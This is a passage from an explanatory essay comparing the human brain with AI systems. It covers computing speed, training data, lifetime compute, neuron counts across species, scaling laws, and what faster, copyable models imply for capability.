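The models are that efficient only when a chip batches many conversations together, and the speaker's brain is also seeing, hearing and controlling the body on the same 20 watts. The comparison is good evidence that a busy data centre can produce text with less energy than a person's brain, but it doesn't show that the chips compute more efficiently in general.

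### Which estimates machines have passed

The table gives the approximate year when each kind of machine first passed each estimate. The supercomputer dates use sustained 64-bit speeds. The other two columns use peak speeds with lower-precision numbers, which makes their dates earlier than they would be under the supercomputer measure.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Supercomputer | One AI chip | $1,000 of AI hardware |
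| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | early 2000s | by 2017 | by 2025 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2005 | 2017 | about 2025 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2022 | about 2026, at 4 bits |
| 10¹⁶ | 2011 | 2024, at 4 bits | not yet |
| 10¹⁷ | 2018 | not yet | not yet |

Supercomputers passed the brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s about 18 years ago, and single chips passed it about four years ago. Two Rubin chips together already reach the higher estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at peak. It is reasonable to say that a single chip will reach it soon. According to Shiller, the speed of AI chips has doubled about every 2.5 years, so this might happen around 2029.

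Hardware has also reached some of the higher estimates. The US supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022, the level that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for simulating individual neurons and their spikes. The largest AI data centres are probably near 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is at least 90 percent likely to be enough. No machine is close to the 10²⁵ FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for simulating the chemistry inside the brain's cells. In Shiller's middle scenario, all the world's AI chips combined would be fast enough to simulate one brain at that level of detail in the late 2030s.

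## What people and AI systems learn from

Comparisons of learning use totals, such as the number of words a learner has encountered or the FLOP used in training, instead of speeds. A large language model learns from far more words than a person does and, on most estimates, uses far more computation. Whether it also takes in more raw data depends on how one counts visual input.

### Words and tokens

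Young children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). At a million a month, a person would hear 240 million words by the age of 20. That is within Mordecki's range of 100 million to a billion words by adulthood, for which he gives no source. Few people can come near the top of his range, which would take 137,000 words a day for 20 years, or about nine hours of daily reading at 250 words a minute.

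*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 10¹² to 10¹³ words for many current models. Some developers have disclosed more. Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English:

3.6 × 10¹³ tokens × 0.75 words/token = 2.7 × 10¹³ words

That is 27,000 to 270,000 times as many words as Mordecki's adult has encountered. The gap is about as wide in bits. At 5 bits per word, a billion words take up about 0.6 gigabytes, well below the 4-gigabyte ceiling for a century of learning. Qwen3's training text takes up about 18 terabytes at 4 bits per token.

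The ratio measures how much text developers supply, which may be far more than a model needs to learn what one person knows. The training text covers programming and many languages and specialist subjects, and no single person studies all of them.

### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. In the March 2024 interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he compared a language model's training text with what a four-year-old has seen. For the model, he took 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each:

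10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes/token = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

For the child, he took 16,000 waking hours and 20 megabytes per second from the eyes to the brain:

16,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 2 × 10⁷ bytes/s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has received almost 60 times as much data as the model, even though a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's text. LeCun concluded that most of what people know comes from observing the world and acting in it.

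In *Model Distillation*, the data scientist Tho Le (2025) explains the 20 megabytes per second as the output of two eyes, each with a million nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes per second. At 2 bits per spike, each fibre would have to fire 40 times a second throughout the child's waking life to carry those 10 bytes, or 80 bits. Zheng and Meister's upper bound for the optic nerve uses a similar rate of 50 spikes a second.

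In a later, more modest version of the argument, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun puts all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and the child's visual input at about the same. Spread over 16,000 hours, the visual input comes to less than one byte, or three to four spikes, per second per fibre, which is more plausible for ordinary life. But the child's input is now about equal to the text, whereas in the earlier version it was almost 60 times as large.

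### How much of it there is to learn

Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain more information than a byte of vision. LeCun's calculation does treat the two differently. He counts 16 bits for each token, which carries only about 4 bits of information, while his visual figure includes everything that stays the same from one moment to the next.

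A rough correction is to compress both. The text then shrinks to about 5 × 10¹² bytes. For vision, suppose that a video stream of 5 megabits per second, roughly enough for high-definition film, captures what the child sees:

5 × 10⁶ bits/s × 5.8 × 10⁷ s ÷ 8 bits/byte ≈ 3.6 × 10¹³ bytes

The child still receives more data, but only about seven times as much. At 1 megabit per second, the two amounts are nearly equal. Even compressed video uses many of its bits to encode details that children don't remember, such as the texture of carpets and leaves.

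Zheng and Meister go much further and argue that the brain learns very little from raw visual input. Besides the 2 bits that the kittens gained from their striped surroundings, they say that a few bits would describe how colours, or coarse and fine detail, are distributed in natural scenes. The brain can reuse such statistics everywhere because its visual circuits consist of repeated parts. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and neurons of one type connect in the same way across the visual field. Similarly, convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, apply one small set of parameters at every position in a picture.

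The 2 bits don't quite measure what the kittens learned. Log₂(180/40) is the average number of bits saved in describing one edge, once the observer knows that the range has narrowed from 180 degrees to 40. Recording the new range takes more. To give its centre and its width, each to the nearest of 180 degrees, takes:

2 × log₂ 180 ≈ 15 bits

Fifteen bits are still very few, so the correction does not change the conclusion about orientation. The problem is extending that conclusion to everything else a child sees. The same reasoning would make text look almost worthless, since a few hundred bits can record how often each letter occurs in English, no matter how much one reads. But text teaches far more than letter frequencies, and scenes also contain faces, tools and cups that fall when dropped. Neither LeCun nor Zheng and Meister count redundancy consistently. LeCun leaves most of it in his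 count of visual data, while Zheng and Meister discard it along with much of what a child could learn.

According to Le's summary, LeCun considers redundancy an advantage because self-supervised learning depends on it. A model trained this way learns by predicting one part of the data from the rest, which is impossible if the parts are unrelated. But there is almost nothing to learn from a film of a blank wall, which is extremely redundant, so the number of bytes in the data isn't a measure of how much there is to learn.

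A learner also needs a way to use the data. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to train models to predict video. He also said that attempts to learn good representations by filling in missing parts of images had essentially failed. Too much detail is unpredictable, so such a model produces a blurry average. He favours predicting an abstract description of the scene instead.

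Studies of blind children test more directly how much the visual bytes matter. In their 1985 book *Language and Experience*, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman showed that blind children learn language well, including words about seeing. When they asked one blind girl to look up, she raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch, and later earned a university degree. Most of LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes are therefore unnecessary for learning language and much of what adults know. This is weaker evidence against his broader claim that intelligence needs some contact with a world, since blind children touch, hear and move, and he allows that even a simulated world might be enough.

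A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that these comparisons should include blind and deafblind people. The reader also points out that leading models train on images as well as text, so counting only the text understates their training data.

### A lifetime of computation

Computation gives another total to compare. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain's first 30 years come to:

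10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 30 years × 3.2 × 10⁷ s/year ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, and that xAI, Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. The comparison with a lifetime depends on the brain figure:

| Brain, FLOP/s | 30 years, FLOP | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
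| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | a fifth as much | 5 times as much |

Grok 4 is ahead across Carlsmith's whole range, but GPT-4 is behind at the top of it.

A person has more computation per word than a model trained with GPT-4's computation, though less in total. With 10²⁴ FLOP and 10⁸ to 10⁹ words, a person has 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per word. The model, if trained on 10¹³ words, would have 2 × 10¹² FLOP per word, at least 500 times less. Most of the brain's computation presumably goes to seeing, moving and other tasks, but people may also learn more from each word because they process it more.

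Ajeya Cotra used the lifetime total in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford it. Her "lifetime anchor" is the estimate that training would take about as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. She gave it only 5 percent of the weight in her combined forecast. Most of the other anchors implied that training would take much more computation.

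The lifetime total leaves out evolution, which had already shaped the structure of a newborn's brain and the ways it learns. Another of Cotra's anchors is meant to include evolution by estimating the computation in all our ancestors' nervous systems, which gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Evolution can't have passed on a trained brain the way a developer copies a trained model, because the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. But it could hold compact rules for wiring and learning, such as those for the retina's 100 cell types, and finding good rules may have taken an enormous search. A measure of one person's learning would leave out that search. A model's training compute similarly leaves out the researchers' failed experiments and the lifetimes of learning that went into the text.

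GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times 10²⁴ FLOP in training. A year later, LeCun pointed out that language models could pass the bar exam, but no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old does, though the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of practice at seeing. So a lifetime's worth of computation wasn't enough to match human learning, at least at the central brain estimate and with the methods of the time. This counts against treating 10²⁴ FLOP as a threshold. It is weaker evidence against thresholds based on higher brain estimates, because at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s the threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP, which GPT-4 didn't reach.

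### Learning from as many words as a child

To find out how much text a model needs, researchers can train one on as many words as a child hears. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, do this with a limit of 10 million or 100 million words. In 2025, the organisers also limited training to about ten passes through the text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some of the 32 models submitted that year did about as well on grammar as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All of them fell short of people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks.

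The grammar test measures how often a model gives the correct sentence a higher probability when two sentences differ in one detail. Guessing scores 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model reviewed scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much like adults.

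On common grammar, a model gets near human scores after training on perhaps twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard, though it reads them several times. That gap is far smaller than a factor of 27,000. But models do much worse on rarer constructions. A GPT-2 model, a design OpenAI released in 2019, scored 65 percent on a test of these after training on 10 million words. It barely beat chance at judging how English forms questions, and increasing the training text from 10 to 50 million words didn't help.

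World knowledge is even harder than grammar to learn from small amounts of text. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of video recorded from young children's point of view in 20 English-speaking families. A small GPT-2 model scored 55 percent on simple grammar when trained on one family's transcripts, which averaged 142,000 tokens, and 67 percent when trained on all 2.8 million tokens. On a test of whether everyday situations are plausible, it scored 50 percent in both cases, the same as guessing. The recordings cover only a small part of what these children heard, and the models were not given the video, so the result doesn't show what a child could learn from words alone.

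Frank's August 2026 study measured how learning changes as experience builds up. He used checklists on which parents had marked the words their children said, for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He pictured each word as a bucket that fills with drops of evidence, and fitted curves in which the odds that a child says a word depend on age:

odds ∝ age^κ

If κ is 1, each drop counts equally and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank takes a higher κ to mean that later drops are bigger. His estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at the lowest estimate, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550.

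He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and tracked how well the models predicted each word. The models' κ values clustered around 1, meaning that a given percentage increase in data removed about the same share of a model's remaining avoidable error at every stage. For children, that share grew as they learned.

Part of this contrast could come from the measures. A child either says a word or doesn't, whereas a model's predictions improve gradually. If learning a word took a few dozen equal steps that came at random times, children would go from not knowing it to knowing it over a narrow range of ages, and the curve could be about as steep as Frank's even if learning never sped up. Children's brains also mature as they hear more words, so age doesn't measure experience alone.

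Better evidence for acceleration comes from how often children hear a word before they say it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a handful of times at the zoo. In Frank's estimates, the number of exposures fell steeply with age for nouns, verbs and function words, much faster than a model with equal drops predicted. Frank suggests that children process speech faster as they grow and use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. He thinks this may be why they need so much less text than language models, but he hasn't tested it by experiment.

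## What surpassing the brain on a number implies for capability

Getting from a lead over the brain on some number to a claim about ability takes an argument with several steps:

1. On some quantity, the AI system's figure is higher than the brain's.
2. That quantity is what limits performance.
3. Somebody has software that can use the extra capacity.
4. So the system performs at least as well as a person.

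Surpassing the brain on a number suggests greater capability only if a shortage of that quantity was holding the system back. Burnett points out that if "power" means watts, any working AI program is already more powerful than the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. A kettle also uses more watts than the brain, but it can't think, because a shortage of watts isn't what stops it. Counts of neurons or FLOP/s look more relevant than watts, but the same condition applies to them.

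### Counting neurons across species

Mammals are useful for testing whether more neurons mean more capability, because their brains are made of similar cells. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, three times the human average of 86 billion. Elephants are not well ahead of people in thinking, which suggests that the total number of neurons does not set the limit.

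But 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, perhaps because controlling a trunk or communicating with very low-pitched sounds takes a lot of them. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain most closely linked to reasoning, has 5.6 billion neurons in the elephant and 16.3 billion in people. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues say this supports the idea that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex.

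The idea passed a real test, since the elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as a person's and could easily have had more neurons. But the researchers had earlier proposed counting neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together, and by that measure the elephant has about three times as many as a person. They could tell which measure was better only because everyone already agreed that people reason better than elephants. Someone comparing a brain with a new kind of machine doesn't know in advance which is more capable.

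Whales may be an exception even in the cortex. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) counted neurons under a microscope in small samples from ten long-finned pilot whales and scaled up to estimate an average of 37.2 billion in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That is almost twice the human number from similar methods. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit*, calculated an even higher total for the killer whale.

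Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) dispute these numbers in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They examined half of a minke whale's brain with the liquid-suspension method used to estimate 86 billion neurons in the human brain, and estimated 3.2 billion neurons for the whale's whole cortex. An earlier study had estimated 12.8 billion from microscope samples. The pattern among related land mammals predicts about 3 billion cortical neurons for a pilot whale and 4.7 billion for a killer whale.

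| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (earlier estimate 12.8 billion) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | no count | 37.2 billion (disputed, prediction about 3 billion) |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the higher estimates to undersampling, because the earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Small samples can't fully explain the difference, since a random sample of 200 neurons should give a total that is typically within about 7 percent of the truth. A fourfold error would also need a bias towards the densest tissue. The killer whale data do contain such a bias. The published density of 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre is an unweighted average of six layers, although the outermost layer is thick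 and has only about 500 per cubic millimetre.

The suspension method could also miscount neurons, because it relies on a stain to tell them from other cells. If the stain had missed the 9.6 billion neurons in dispute, they would add only 7 percent to the minke cortex's 133 billion other cells, and that count would still look normal. I find no sign that this happened, and the lower neuron count fits the pattern in related animals.

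 The evidence favours the lower numbers, but they come from a single minke whale, and those for pilot and killer whales are predictions.

Even the high count for the pilot whale would be weak evidence of ability. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists a study in which the number of cortical neurons in people ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion, with an average of 21 billion. The pilot whale's supposed lead over the human average is therefore smaller than the difference between the highest and lowest counts in that study.

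The neurons may also differ in what they can do. A minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter, less branched dendrites than a giraffe's, and Ridgway and colleagues warn that neurons from different species may not be comparable. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) proposes that rodents, other primates, humans and whales differ in how their brains generate and pass on feedback signals, and that adding neurons wouldn't change this. The proposal is theoretical and doesn't settle the matter. But if neuron counts are hard to compare between two mammals, comparing a brain's synapses with an AI system's parameters is even harder.

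### Fast computers without the software

Supercomputers passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, in 2008. No program at the time could hold an open-ended conversation, and ChatGPT didn't appear until 2022. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the range Carlsmith found most plausible.

The 2008 machines were fast enough to run a chatbot. Llama-3 405B needs about 8.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to write 100 tokens a second, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cover 12 copies, if the memory could keep up. But nobody had a trained model to run, and a 2008 machine couldn't have produced one in a useful time. Using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training:

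2 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 2 × 10¹⁰ s ≈ 630 years

At full speed, Fugaku could have done the same arithmetic in about 19 months.

This makes the case for hardware look stronger than the 14-year delay suggests. Moravec once told the economist Robin Hanson that he considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI". He and Kurzweil both knew that a fast machine also needs software, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the subject. But their dates didn't account for the resources needed to create the software. As Carlsmith explains, training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. A forecast based on the speed needed to run a mind can therefore be years too early, even if hardware is the bottleneck.

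AI researchers in 2008 lacked the transformer as well as the hardware. Google researchers published this network design, which is behind most of today's language models, in 2017. AI Impacts treats hardware and software as partly interchangeable, so that many combinations of the two give the same performance. On that view, better software reduces the hardware a task needs, so no single number of FLOP/s marks the point at which a machine can do it.

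### Ability with fewer connections

A system can also have far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses and still outperform people at a task. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero plays Go far better than any person, with a network of only tens of millions of parameters. Most of a Go player's brain is doing other things, but even a millionth of its 10¹⁴ synapses would outnumber those parameters. AlphaGo Zero made up for its small size with practice, training on about 4.9 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

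Language models do this over a much wider range of subjects. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, about 1/150 of the low estimate for the number of synapses in the brain. DeepSeek reported that the model scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Experts with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited scored about 70 percent on the same test. Answering exam questions is only a small part of a scientist's work, but the result shows that a system can match experts on a hard test with fewer parameters than a brain has synapses.

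Hinton compares a brain's 100 trillion connections with the trillion or so in a chatbot. In an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the chatbot's greater knowledge suggests it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton's (2023) abstract for a talk at MIT, gives two reasons why this might be so. The first is backpropagation, the standard training procedure, which calculates how changing each connection would affect the error and adjusts them all accordingly. Hinton thinks it scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware, which, like the brain, computes with continuously varying physical quantities. The second is that copies of a model can pool what they learn. Pooling explains how a model gets through so much data, but it doesn't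 explain why each connection would hold more.

The amount of data may explain most of the difference in knowledge between AI models and people. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on 27,000 to 270,000 times as many words as an adult has encountered. If such a model knew a thousand times as much as a person, the person would still have learned 27 to 270 times as much from each word, so the brain's way of learning would be better by that measure.

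The brain and the model also differ in how much data they learn from relative to their number of connections. A 70-year life lasts about 2.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has about 45,000 synapses for every second of experience. The model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. The model therefore has to fit a lot of data into few connections, while the brain has less reason to pack information tightly into its synapses.

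Hinton also counts every synapse in the human brain, including those used for seeing, walking and recognising voices. But he compares the kind of knowledge that people write down, which is what chatbots train on. A test of carrying a full tray through a crowded room would favour the brain.

Hinton can reply, as he argued at the CBMM panel, that the brain's advantage in learning from little data shrinks once a model has been trained. According to a transcript hosted by Rose-Hulman, a speaker who appears to be Hinton also said there that for 50 years he had expected AI to work better the more it resembled the brain, but that he no longer really believed this. The evidence supports his narrower point that a system can know more than a person even with fewer connections than a brain, but it doesn't establish that backpropagation is a better way to learn.

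### Where training compute predicts performance

Within one family of models, a capacity figure can predict performance very well. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is the average amount of information needed to specify the next token with the model's help. A lower loss means better predictions. When they chose the model size well for each amount of training compute C, the loss L followed a simple rule:

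L ∝ C^−0.05

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11 percent reduction. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The rule can't hold forever, because text is never completely predictable, but it held over many powers of ten of compute.

Small reductions in loss can come with large gains in capability, and the rule doesn't predict which tasks a model will learn to do. The rule applies only to models with similar designs, data and training methods. A brain differs from a language model in all of these, so we can't use the rule to find an equally capable model from the brain's FLOP/s.

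Even among language models, a model trained with less compute can be more capable if its developer uses different methods. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was still better on most tests. Epoch AI thinks this is because OpenAI gained more from additional training on problems such as mathematics and programming than it would have from a larger initial run on text.

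Researchers call such improvements gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that less compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of the yearly gain run from about 3 times to about 60 times, depending on which measure of performance researchers hold fixed, such as how well a model predicts text or how well it scores on an exam. Over two years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 9 at the low end and 3,600 at the high end. The computing power that a dollar buys, growing at 30 percent a year, would increase by a factor of only 1.7 over the same period.

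Zheng and Meister's doubling of computing power every two years would achieve little by itself. Over ten years it would multiply compute by 32, which by Kaplan's rule lowers the loss by only 16 percent. Progress has been much faster because developers have also spent far more on training and found better methods.

### Six months in 2026

Performance can change quickly while hardware changes little, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. The ARC Prize Foundation released this benchmark in March 2026. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of the environments. According to the foundation, the best leading model scored 0.5 percent at release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the foundation's standard setup.

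The speed of AI chips has been doubling about every 2.5 years, or 15 percent in six months. NVIDIA's Rubin chip is a bigger step, but HotHardware reported that it began shipping only in August, probably too late to have trained a model released on 3 September. No estimate of the brain's capacity changed in those months either, so someone tracking only the ratio between the chip and the brain would have seen almost no change.

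The comparison doesn't rule out that the improvement took more computation. Developers can use more chips as well as faster ones, and Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for leading models grows four to five times a year, which would roughly double it in six months. Developers could also prepare for the benchmark after seeing what it involved. And a score can rise suddenly when a system gets past one obstacle, such as keeping track of what it has already tried, so a score 125 times higher doesn't mean 125 times the ability.

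Another result from September separates the effects of software and hardware more cleanly. The ARC Prize Foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its working text. The model scored 99.9 percent with these features and 62.7 percent without them on the same day. Its parameters, and therefore its storage capacity, were the same in both tests. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models and doesn't claim that either result amounts to general human-level intelligence.

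### What brain estimates can add to a forecast

Carlsmith and Cotra use brain estimates more cautiously than Moravec and Kurzweil did, and don't assume that a machine becomes as capable as a person when its speed passes the brain's. In her forecast, Cotra uses the brain estimate to guess how much computation a sufficiently capable model might need to run, which helps her estimate how large the model must be and how much computation its training would take.

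Every link in this chain adds uncertainty, and Carlsmith says that even if his best guesses are right, it doesn't follow that AI will match the brain anytime soon. But the approach was useful in 2020, when no AI system was close enough to human performance on most work for anyone to extrapolate from its results, and a rough estimate of how much computation might be enough was better than none. The estimate also gives a reason to doubt claims that human-level performance would need an impossible amount of hardware.

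Forecasters now have years of test results from capable models. These results are more direct evidence than brain estimates of what the next models will do, although tests can miss much of what a job involves. Brain estimates are still useful for studying what tests can't measure, such as how far performance could improve before reaching a physical limit.

### Bodies and societies

Some critics think the comparison would fail even with a better number. A February 2026 article in The Conversation argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so measuring AI against an isolated individual is a "category error". Scientists rely on shared methods and institutions, and language developed through thousands of years of social interaction. Infants learn through touch, movement and shared attention, while a language model learns from text.

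History supports the collective part of this argument. Human brains have changed very little in the past 10,000 years, but people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. Counting neurons or estimating FLOP/s would have revealed almost none of that progress, which came from accumulated knowledge and better ways of working together. Their role is similar to that of software in a computer.

The same point also favours AI, because a language model trains on much of what societies have written down. Like a student, it doesn't have to rediscover calculus. The Conversation objects that this record is lopsided, since around 80 percent of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. This imbalance is a good reason to expect a model to know less about some cultures than others, but it doesn't show that a person would do better, since any one person also knows only a few languages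 and cultures.

The article's claim that AI systems process information in isolation is weaker. Developers already run groups of AI agents that divide up work and exchange messages, and copies of a model can share what they learn during training. These systems aren't isolated, though whether they cooperate in the full human sense is a separate question.

The argument about bodies is strongest for tasks that need one, such as nursing or repairing a roof. For translation or proving a theorem, a judge can compare the results without deciding whether the system has a body or understands as people do. The critics are right that success on such tasks isn't everything people mean by intelligence, but for many practical purposes what matters is which tasks a system can do.

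### The same ability, faster and in more copies

If an AI system were exactly as good at a job as one skilled person, its higher numbers would still matter in other ways, such as speed. A model that writes 40 times as fast as a typist could produce a year's worth of the typist's text in about nine days.

Few jobs consist only of writing, however. If a share w of the working time goes to waiting for things the system can't speed up, such as experiments or replies from people, and it does the rest s times as fast, then:

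overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If s is 40 and waiting takes a tenth of the original time, the whole job goes about 8 times as fast. If waiting takes half the original time, the job goes less than twice as fast, however large s is.

Copying a model saves the time it takes to train a replacement. A person needs about 20 years to grow up and learn a profession. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection could transfer in about two days. A person speaking at the 13 bits/s of ordinary conversation would need about 8,800 years to convey as many bits as that model can store. People can teach without passing on everything they know, but they can't transfer a skill directly to someone else.

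The copies also share the original's mistakes. If three people each answer a question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. Three copies that always give the same answer are still right only 80 percent of the time. Adding randomness makes the answers differ, but it doesn't remove a misconception they all learned.

Running copies in parallel helps most when correct answers are easy to check. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

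1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer. A computer can check a formal proof or test a program, so a large group of copies could solve problems that a single copy almost always fails to solve. The group would be more capable than a person even if each copy were only as capable as one. This doesn't work if no copy has any chance of succeeding, or if nobody can tell which answer is right.

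Speed can also determine what someone is able to do if the surroundings change. Zheng and Meister expect that once the last human driver retires, people will rebuild roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second. They advise humans to stay off such roads. A person driving there would be as skilled as before, but too slow to use the road safely.
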